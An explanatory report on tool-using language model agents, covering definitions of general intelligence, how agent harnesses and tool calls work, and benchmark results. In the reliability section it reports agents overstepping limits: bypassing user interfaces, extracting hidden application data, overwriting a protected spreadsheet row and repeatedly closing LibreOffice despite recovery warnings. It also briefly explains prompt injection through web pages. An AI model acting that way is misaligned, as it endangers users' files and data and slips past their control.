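# Can tool-using language model agents reach general adaptive reasoning?

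## What is a tool-using agent, and what would count as general adaptive reasoning?

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network that predicts text, to do tasks with other software. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a code interpreter. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. Programmers already widely use agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

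Such agents do much useful work on the kinds of tasks their developers prepared them for. Researchers disagree about whether they can also handle kinds that nobody prepared them for, as a person does in the first weeks of an unfamiliar job. Some think agents can't, because of how language models are designed or trained.

### The language model

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

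Almost all current language models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so the network performs the same number of sequential steps per token whether the question is easy or hard. In each layer, an operation called attention draws on earlier tokens, but only those within a limited span called the context window. The model loses access to anything outside this window unless the surrounding software stores it and puts it back.

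Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 2019 to 2024 as a period in which models kept improving through more data and computing power, with no further change of architecture. After pretraining, a model only continues the text it receives. Further training on sample answers and human ratings makes it follow instructions.

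In 2022 researchers found that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This helps because each step goes back into the context window, where later steps can build on it, so a hard problem can receive more computation than an easy one.

Developers then began to train the chain of thought itself, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as calculations with known answers or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct results. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, describe a widely used version in which the model produces a group of answers to the same question and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the update makes the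 reasoning in those two more probable and the reasoning in the other six less so. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Models with this extra training are called reasoning models, and they differ greatly from their predecessors. ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, consists of small puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without a reasoning step still did poorly on it in March 2026. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what success on the puzzles means, notes that reasoning models score close to the maximum.

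A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so any information it gains during a ten-hour task exists only as text in its context window or in files that the software keeps for it.

### From model to agent

A model alone only produces text. To act, it needs tools and a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and controls when it stops. When the context window fills up, the harness may replace the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction.

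Liu and colleagues put the agent's behaviour at each step into a short formula. Let h be the history so far (everything the agent has observed, thought and done), z the next piece of reasoning and a the next action. Then

P(z, a | h) = P(z | h) × P(a | h, z)

At each step, the model first generates reasoning from the history, then chooses an action based on both the history and that reasoning. The result of the action is added to the history, and the next step begins. The agent never has direct access to the true state of the world, only to what its tools return. For instance, a calendar tool shows the entries in a colleague's calendar, but not the appointment she forgot to enter.

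The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with a plain harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's internal reasoning between turns and used compaction. Such scores measure the model and harness together, so a claim about what the model can do is often a claim about both.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways to improve an agent. In-context methods leave the model's weights unchanged and improve the agent's instructions, its search for a plan or the notes it keeps. Post-training methods change the weights so that a successful strategy becomes part of the model.

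### What "general" means

General adaptive reasoning is the ability to work out and master new kinds of tasks, across as wide a range as people can, with about as little experience as people need. The condition about experience comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google.

Chollet objected to judging machines by their skill at particular tasks such as chess. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game and learning it takes some general ability. But a machine's developers can give it the same skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data, without making it any better at learning something else.

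His limiting case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in storage and repeats the response recorded there. With enough recorded situations, the table could play any video game well, but it would be useless for anything else. A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below championship level found reliable ways to beat it.

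Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. A fair comparison must account for what each system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how much the test differs from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they could not have expected, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

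He also graded how far a system can go beyond its experience. An image classifier that recognises cats in photographs it has not seen before is at the low end. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would rank much higher. People rank higher still, since they take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met. For the higher grades, the task has to be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because otherwise its success may come from their foresight.

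None of this requires the ability to solve every conceivable problem. People are poor at four-dimensional puzzles, and Chollet used the range of human tasks as his standard because it is the only one we can sensibly apply. He also said other definitions of intelligence could be valid for other purposes.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run tests of this kind, uses the idea to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its page *ARC-AGI Series* rejects a popular alternative definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, on the ground that skill at particular jobs is a poor proxy for intelligence.

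This approach is weakest at the step from definition to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, warns that a benchmark drawn from one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took another route. Their standard is an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. To make this measurable they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of test results, and derived ten domains from it:

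- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storage of new long-term memories
- retrieval from long-term memory
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain contributes a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The Hendrycks and colleagues website lists scores for only those two models, so we can infer little from them about the systems of late 2026. The researchers acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice, and they advise readers to look at the whole profile because a decent total can hide a severe weakness in one domain.

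Only one of the ten domains, on-the-spot reasoning, comes close to what Chollet means by intelligence. It covers new problems that a person cannot solve from habit alone, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten on it. Most of the other domains cover what a system already knows or can already do.

A system could do well by one of these approaches and fail by the other. Suppose an assistant can work out the rules of any unfamiliar puzzle or game with as little trial and error as a person needs, but forgets everything overnight. It would do well on Chollet's kind of test. *PotARCin* states that "skill acquisition" in the grid puzzles means inferring a rule within one task, and that lasting learning is a separate matter. The same assistant fails by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores zero for storing new memories and so cannot total more than 90%. They describe a system in almost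 exactly this condition as suffering from "amnesia".

Read strictly, ARC Prize's definition would arguably exclude the forgetful assistant too, even though the assistant would pass ARC Prize's tests. People can learn the violin or a trade, which takes years, and a system that starts over each morning never could.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. A developer might collect practice material for every kind of question in the ten domains and train a system until it scored 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that examiners guard against this by rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones, but a system with enough practice could answer those correctly too. By Chollet's standard, its score would reflect the training its developer supplied rather than the system's own intelligence.

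### Three claims that people run together

Suppose someone says that language models can, or cannot, reason generally. The statement might refer to any of three systems.

- **The bare model:** a language model with fixed weights, a context window and room to write out its reasoning.
- **The agent:** the same model with tools, stored notes and a harness.
- **The agent with continued training:** a system whose weights also go on changing in response to what it meets.

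The claim about the bare model is the most ambitious. If it is true, so are the other two, since a model that could manage alone could leave its tools unused. The reverse does not hold, so an argument against the bare model may not apply to the agent. For example, a proof that some long calculation cannot fit into one pass through a network with a fixed number of layers does not rule out a model doing it by writing down intermediate results, or an agent doing it with a code interpreter.

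Fixed weights may also prevent a system from learning from experience. That would be an objection to the bare model, but it would apply to an agent that keeps written notes only if the notes are a poor substitute for learning. It would not apply to a system that continues to train.

*ARC-AGI-3*, which appeared before GPT-6 Astra, raises a different objection to continued training. It claims that reasoning models could automate a field only if the underlying model already knew enough about it and there was an exact way to check correctness. If that is still true, more training will bring new skills mainly in fields where someone has first assembled the data and built the check.

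Continued training supports a claim of generality only to the extent that the system can learn from modest experience without people preparing each new subject for it. Suppose an agent fails at a certain kind of tax form, and engineers respond by collecting ten thousand such forms, writing a program to check the answers and retraining the model. The new version can do the forms, but the engineers did most of the adapting, and the model needed far more examples than a trainee accountant would.

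ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and execute code, and for one maze game the model built its own route-finding and combat programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, and notes that the people in its comparison group had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and regard very long context windows and search tools as workarounds that can hide a lack of memory. People also rely on notebooks and search engines, and which aids to allow depends partly on what one wants to know. An employer cares what the model and its tools can do together, while a researcher who wants to understand the model itself has reason to remove the tools.

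Chollet's vocabulary leaves the status of a language model somewhat open. He distinguished an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen snapshot of what the system has learned about a task. In his example of a network trained on one game, the training procedure belongs to the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. By these definitions, a language model with fixed weights looks like a skill program. But it can also infer the rule of a new puzzle from a few examples in its context window, which looks a lot like acquiring a skill.

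Some industry leaders think the threshold has been reached or is very near. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that he personally thought so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither named a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was sceptical and replied to Huang, "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Chollet is also a sceptic, and called language models a dead end for AGI in an interview from around the time ARC Prize was founded in 2024 (recalled in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). ARC Prize now takes a position between the two, crediting Astra with meaningful progress towards generalization but declining to call it AGI.

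## How does an agent use a browser, a calendar and other tools?

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 someone asks an assistant to "move Thursday's dentist appointment to my first free afternoon next week and book it on the clinic's site". The assistant can use the person's calendar and a browser already signed in to that site. The task is invented, but the tool calls below use a simplified version of the format in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial for programmers who use the company's Claude models.

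### One task, step by step

The harness sends the model the request, the current date and a list of tools. It includes the date because the model has no clock and could not otherwise work out which Thursday the user means. Each entry in the tool list has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs. This one is for reading the calendar:

```json
{
  "name": "find_events",
  "description": "Return the user's events between two dates.",
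  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The list also contains `update_event`, which changes a calendar entry, and browser tools such as `navigate` and `left_click`. The model works only from the tools' descriptions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the code behind a programmer's own tool.

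To find the appointment and next week's free afternoons, the model writes:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "find_events",
 "input": {"from": "2026-10-08", "to": "2026-10-16"}}
```

The harness recognises this text as a tool call, queries the calendar program and returns the answer:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "content": [
  {"event_id": "e17", "title": "Dentist",
   "start": "2026-10-08T15:00", "end": "2026-10-08T15:30"},
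  {"event_id": "e21", "title": "Budget meeting",
   "start": "2026-10-12T14:00", "end": "2026-10-12T16:00"},
  {"event_id": "e24", "title": "Site visit",
   "start": "2026-10-14T13:00", "end": "2026-10-14T17:00"}
]}
```

The model now writes in its reasoning that there is a meeting on Monday afternoon, so Tuesday 13 October is the first free afternoon. It then calls `navigate` with the address of the clinic's booking page.

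A browser tool can return a page in two forms. One is the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, buttons and form fields that browsers produce for screen readers. For the clinic's page, it might look like this:

```
heading  "Change your appointment"
text     "Current appointment: Thu 8 Oct, 15:00"
button   "Tue 13 Oct, 14:30"    ref 31
button   "Thu 15 Oct, 14:00"    ref 32
button   "Fri 16 Oct, 09:00"    ref 33
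```

A browser agent can receive a page as an accessibility tree, which is an outline that identifies each button exactly. The model then responds with a call such as `left_click` on item 31. The page can also be sent as a screenshot, which works even for programs that have no usable outline. The model then gives the position of the click in pixels, for instance `"coordinate": [412, 386]`, and the harness sends back a new screenshot. The toolset in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* (August 2026) supports both forms.

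A step now fails because another patient has just taken the Tuesday appointment. The page reloads with the message "This time is no longer available". The browser tool returns no error, because the click itself worked. The message is the only sign of the failure, and the model has to take account of it.

Other failures produce an explicit error message. If the model called `update_event` without identifying the event, the harness could return "Missing parameter: event_id" and flag the result as an error. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

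The model can recover from the lost appointment by using the calendar result, which is still in its context window. The user is busy on Wednesday afternoon but free on Thursday, when the clinic has an opening at 14:00. Thursday is not the user's first free afternoon, though. The model could take the request to mean the first afternoon that suits both the user and the clinic, or it could ask the user.

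The model selects the Thursday time, and the page displays a "Confirm" button. The harness requires the user's approval before any booking, so it pauses and shows the proposed change. After the user accepts, the model clicks the button and the page displays a confirmation. The model calls `update_event` to move the calendar entry only after that confirmation, so that a failed booking would not leave a wrong entry in the calendar.

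Finally, the model writes a message giving the user the new time. The message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop. The harness does not check whether the appointment exists, so the loop would also end if the model had misread the confirmation page.

### How models came to do this

A model that has only been pretrained cannot operate a browser like this, because it doesn't know the format of the commands. To teach GPT-3 the commands, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built a text-only browser at OpenAI and collected about 6,000 examples of people using it to answer questions. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate those people.

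At each step, GPT-3 received a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page. It had to respond with one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Any other output wasted a step, and the evaluation allowed at most 100 steps. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only record of earlier steps was in the summary.

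Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than its demonstrators. The researchers therefore also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and trained a second network to predict such judgements. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second network scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A language model could thus match people at one kind of task in a simple browser, after training on thousands of examples of people doing it.

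Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, needed far fewer examples. They left the weights of Google's PaLM model fixed and put between one and six worked examples in its input. Each example mixed written thoughts with actions and their results, and PaLM continued in the same pattern on a new task. Formally, they treated a thought as an extra kind of action. If A is the set of actions that the environment allows and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from the combined set

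Â = A ∪ L

An action from A affects or queries the outside world and brings back a result. A thought from L only adds text to the history, where it can guide later actions. In the dentist task, the model's note that Tuesday is the first free afternoon is a thought.

ReAct succeeded more often than systems trained on thousands of examples or more, by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and 10 points on a simulated shopping site. Compared with reasoning without tools, ReAct scored higher on a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly lower on questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%).

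Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on the Wikipedia questions. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures with tools, compared with 16% without. In one frequent error, the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct succeeds because it alternates thoughts and actions. It attributes the results in tasks such as the household game to how closely the worked examples resemble the new task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could hurt performance. If this is right, the model was largely adapting a solution already supplied in the prompt.

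Both WebGPT and ReAct relied on people to show the model when a tool was useful. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, automated that judgement. They worked with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar that simply returned the current date. After a handful of demonstrations for each tool, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into a large body of ordinary text. Software ran the calls, and the researchers kept only those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict. Their rule was to keep a call if

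L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L is the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next few tokens. It is a weighted average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each actual token. The first token after the call counts most, and tokens beyond the fifth don't count.

L⁺ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but not its result. The margin τ sets how much the result has to reduce the loss.

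For example, one text in the collection was a notice of opening hours that mentioned "Friday, March 10". Just before "March 10", the model inserted a calendar call, which returned the date Thursday 9 March 2017. This reduced the loss by 2.11. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the (geometric) average probability of the following tokens rose about eightfold. In another text, about hospital patients, a pointless calculator call dividing 85 by 23 increased the loss by 0.02, so the rule would discard that call.

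After training on the remaining calls, GPT-J beat a version of GPT-3 about 25 times its size on a range of tests. But it could not have moved the dentist appointment, which requires using one tool's output as another's input. The researchers had generated each call independently, so the training text contained no examples of this. The model also couldn't browse search results or refine a query.

A deeper limitation for such tasks is that the rule rewards a tool call for helping to predict existing text, and no such text exists for a booking that hasn't happened yet.

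### Training, connections and screens

Reinforcement learning can reward success at the task itself. A developer can build a copy of a booking site with fictional patients, so that mistakes don't affect a real clinic, and let the model try many times to move an appointment. After each attempt, a program checks the copy's database and gives a reward if the new appointment is there, the old one is gone and nothing else has changed. The developer then resets the site for the next attempt.

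Liu and colleagues cite Search-R1 and DeepRetrieval as systems that use reinforcement learning to train models to search or use tools over several steps. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new reasoning ability or strengthens what the model already had.

Training also makes the model familiar with particular tools. Anthropic publishes its own tool formats for common jobs such as editing files, running commands and controlling a browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. It recommends these formats to programmers because Claude calls them more reliably than equivalent custom tools and recovers better from errors. Anthropic gives no figures for the difference.

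This evidence supports both sides of the argument about generality. Most of the tools Claude calls are ones programmers defined for their own applications, so it can evidently use a tool from a description alone. But if a familiar tool works better than an unfamiliar one that does the same job, part of the skill depends on practice with a specific format. The critics of ReAct found a similar dependence on worked examples, though on a much smaller scale.

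The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic released in late 2024, makes it easier to connect agents to tools. The developer of a calendar service can write one server program that supplies tool descriptions and carries out calls in the standard format, and any compatible agent can use it. Connecting ten agent programs to fifty services could require 500 separate pieces of software without a standard, but it takes about 60 with one, because each agent program and each service needs only one piece.

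*Playwright MCP* is a server of this kind for web browsers. It gives the model a page's accessibility tree, so even a model that cannot process images can use the server. When many tools are connected, their descriptions take up room in the context window. For large collections, OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends a search feature that loads the descriptions of rarely used tools only when the model needs them.

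Many services, probably including the dentist's booking page, have no connector. Computer-use models operate these services through the same screens that people use. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the model returns a list of actions, and the harness runs them in order and sends back an updated screenshot. The loop repeats until the model requests no more actions.

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser. Its model combined GPT-4o's ability to process images with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. Browsers with built-in agents, including Comet, Dia and ChatGPT Atlas, appeared the same year. In 2026, Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announced the general availability of computer use for developers and a new browser tool that reads a page's structure as well as its image. Anthropic also gave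 its desktop assistant its own browser. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* lists the browser's uses, which include filling in forms and working through portals without connectors.

When an agent browses the web, text from the pages enters the same context window as the user's request, so a malicious page can contain instructions that the model then follows. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is one reason to require a person's approval before the agent makes a purchase or booking.

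### Planning ahead or deciding after each result

In the dentist task, the model ran again after every tool result, for a total of seven calls: one to read the calendar, one to open the booking page, three for clicks, one to update the calendar and one for the final message. Alternatively, the model could write the whole sequence of tool calls at the start and let ordinary software execute it.

Deciding after each result costs time and money. Every tool call adds at least one round trip between the model and the harness, and each new request includes the whole history so far. If every step adds k tokens and the task takes n steps, the model has to process roughly

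k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per step, a 20-step task produces a history of 20,000 tokens but requires the model to process 210,000. Providers can save much of the repeated computation by storing it between requests, but the model still has to run 20 times. A bad early step can also do lasting damage, because a misleading search result or an invented fact stays in the history and can influence everything after it.

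Planning ahead avoids much of this. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) describes two earlier systems that plan ahead. In ReWOO, the model writes a complete plan before it has any tool results. Other software then gathers the evidence, and a final step combines it into an answer. LLMCompiler works out which tool calls depend on others and runs the independent ones at the same time.

Enabe's own system has the model write a plan along with its assumptions, weak points and rules for handling foreseeable problems. Ordinary software then executes the plan and checks whether the results are still trustworthy, and the model writes the answer. This normally takes two model calls. If the check fails, the model can repair the plan once, for a maximum of three calls.

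Enabe compared this system with ReAct on six benchmarks, using four language models. The system gave more exactly correct answers than ReAct in 16 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and model, though this count doesn't measure how large the differences were. It did best on tasks that involved looking up information or splitting a problem into parts, while ReAct remained preferable for tasks that required substantial adaptation along the way. This pattern makes sense, since a fixed plan saves effort only when the steps are predictable.

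Planning ahead requires someone or something to foresee what might go wrong. A plan for the dentist task could include the rule "if the appointment has gone, try the next free afternoon". A rule for a clinic that had changed its booking system overnight, or now required a form from new patients, would be much harder to write in advance. An agent that decides what to do after each result has a chance to respond to such surprises, but it may still fail to, as ReAct did when it got stuck in repetitive loops.

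Many agents mix the two approaches. In Anthropic's tutorial, the calendar tool reads one day at a time, but a model that needs five days can request all five at once because no request depends on another. OpenAI's computer-use loop accepts several clicks and keystrokes between screenshots. In one OpenAI variant, the model writes code that performs a short group of browser actions and then checks the screen.

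### What limits an agent's scope

An agent that can move a dentist appointment may be unable to do many other things, and the reasons vary. People impose some of the limits:

- The tool list determines which actions are possible. In a demonstration by OpenAI, the harness allows only screenshots and a left click on one particular button.
- Permissions and confirmations determine which actions need approval. Anthropic leaves the connection between its desktop app and the user's Chrome browser off by default, and the user has to enable it for each conversation. Google has a safety system that can check each action its computer-use model proposes.
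- A budget caps the number of steps or the amount of money. OpenAI's demonstration allows at most six requests to the model. For tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, the loop pauses at a set number of rounds, but a programmer can send the conversation back to continue it.
- The goal comes from someone else. The agent in the example did not decide that the appointment should move, and it stopped once it had reported the new time.

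These limits are a poor measure of what the model could do without them, and in 2026 developers reported agents acting outside their assigned scope. Permissions are also a poor measure of ability, since an agent with full access to a company's accounts may still be unable to balance them.

Other limits come from the system itself. A long task may not fit in the context window without compaction, which can lose details. If the summary of the dentist task left out Wednesday's site visit, the model could book an appointment during that visit. Budgets are partly a system limit too, because people set them in response to the cost of running the model at every step.

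The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works. A receptionist who rebooked appointments every day would soon learn that the clinic's Tuesday slots fill quickly, but the agent would start from the same point next month unless the harness had saved a note about it.

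## How reliable are agents on routine tasks, and do they adapt when a tool fails?

The best agents succeed on about nine in ten short computer tasks, but they finish fewer than half of tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two.

The usual test of short tasks is OSWorld, which gives an agent a desktop with ordinary programs and jobs that take a person about two minutes. The best agent scored 90.2% in August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Specialised agents can also do almost all of the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone test, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

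Results like these suggest that routine computer work is nearly solved. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tested this with 108 longer tasks.

### An afternoon of office work

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a guide in a PDF, operate an old reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts and match it to emails and bank charges. It also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should stop and ask.

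The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. To make the tests repeatable, the researchers built their own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. A language model simulates the user and answers questions using a fixed set of facts.

At the end of each task, software checks the state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Most checks are ordinary programs, but a language model judges things like whether an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.5% of the total score.

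Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports two scores based on the checkpoints. Full completion is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task. At release, the best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close on the partial score, with 49.5%, but fully completed only 13.0% of tasks.

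If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it will pass all of them only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25% of the time. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause an agent to fail several, but the example shows how an agent can do most of a job well and still rarely finish it. Partial credit also has limited value to the user, since an expense claim with the wrong account code may be sent back.

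More effort improved scores only in some cases. GPT-5.5 scored about the same whether the researchers allowed it 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5 and cost roughly $72 a task, compared with $25. It gained 5 points in partial credit and almost 8 points in full completion.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But length explains less of an agent's success here than in software engineering, where it is the main factor. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, with an average partial score below 0.3, and only 11% were easy. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts around the screen. A person can easily close it, but the agent works from a screenshot, so the button has moved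 by the time it clicks.

### Later scores

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. According to Steel, which keeps tables of agent results, this is a partial score, so the corresponding figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not its completion rate of 20.6%. The two partial scores still aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark, ran only the tasks that run offline, and simulated response times. The fairest comparison is with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% in the same kind of simulation and took almost twice as long per task.

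| System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark team's own test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | OpenAI's simulation |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's simulation, offline subset |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Developer's own test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's own test, with modified tasks and grading |

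According to Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* page, OpenAI had not published a full-completion score for Sol as of July. The two later systems with both scores give some idea of how many tasks an agent with a partial score in the seventies fully completes. Simular's agent Sai has almost the same partial score as Astra but completes only 28% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scores five points higher on partial credit and completes 42%. Astra's full-completion rate could plausibly be in that range, but it could also be outside it because the tests differ.

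The developers ran all these later tests themselves, and Simular also helped create the benchmark. Even so, the scores probably reflect real improvement, since two companies reported higher rates of full completion than the June record. If Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading made little difference, the best completion rate doubled within a few months, but more than half the tasks were still unfinished.

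### How long tasks go wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents usually failed because they lost track of the task. They forgot conditions in the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived along the way, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made different mistakes on a purchase-order task. While the agent is reading one request, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval.

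The agents also spent little effort on their own mistakes. Recovery and repair together accounted for less than 7% of each model's activity.

When something blocked the agents, they often found a workaround. In about a third of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that the researchers examined, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from inside an application. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. The agents were adapting in a sense, since nobody had given them these workarounds, but a careful assistant would have asked before risking someone's unsaved files.

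### Succeeding every time

A person who delegates a routine job wants it done properly every time, which an average success rate doesn't measure. The 2024 benchmark tau-bench introduced a measure of this consistency. Its agents handle customer requests for a simulated shop or airline, such as returning an item, while a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's written policy, and a program checks the company's database afterwards.

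The measure is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each attempt.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

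pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same agent's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is above 99.99%. This is a sensible measure if someone can pick out the correct attempt, as a programmer can by running tests. It is the wrong measure for refunds, because the customer receives whatever the agent does first.

The formula p^k assumes that the agent is equally good at every task. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 17%. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 80%, but its pass^8 is 80%. The second agent is much easier to use, because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

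To measure pass^k, researchers therefore have to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. The final score is the average across tasks.

In the original tau-bench results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026. A successor, tau²-bench, is harder because the customer and the agent both act in a shared environment, so the agent must coordinate its actions with the customer's.

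Newer models can still be inconsistent in ways an average would hide. In an experiment from July 2026, one model handled the same kind of request in 16 separate sessions. It used the right tools almost every time in some sessions and almost never in others, depending on which tools it happened to settle on early.

### When a working tool stops working

Ye (2026) ran that experiment in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, which adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of mental flexibility. In the original test, a person sorts cards by a rule they have to guess, such as colour or shape, while the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect". After several correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without warning.

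Ye gave agents a series of requests to schedule meetings and three groups of tools for finding a free time. The groups did the same job and took the same inputs under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure with no explanation.

The tools in group A worked for the first 15 requests and those in group B for the next 25. Ye then copied the saved session and continued it in three ways, with group B still working, group A working again, or group C working for the first time. After another 25 requests, Ye took the two copies in which the working group had changed, split each again in the same way, and ran the new copies for 25 more requests, for a total of 90 along each path. Since the copies shared a history, any difference between them came from the change of tools and the model's randomness.

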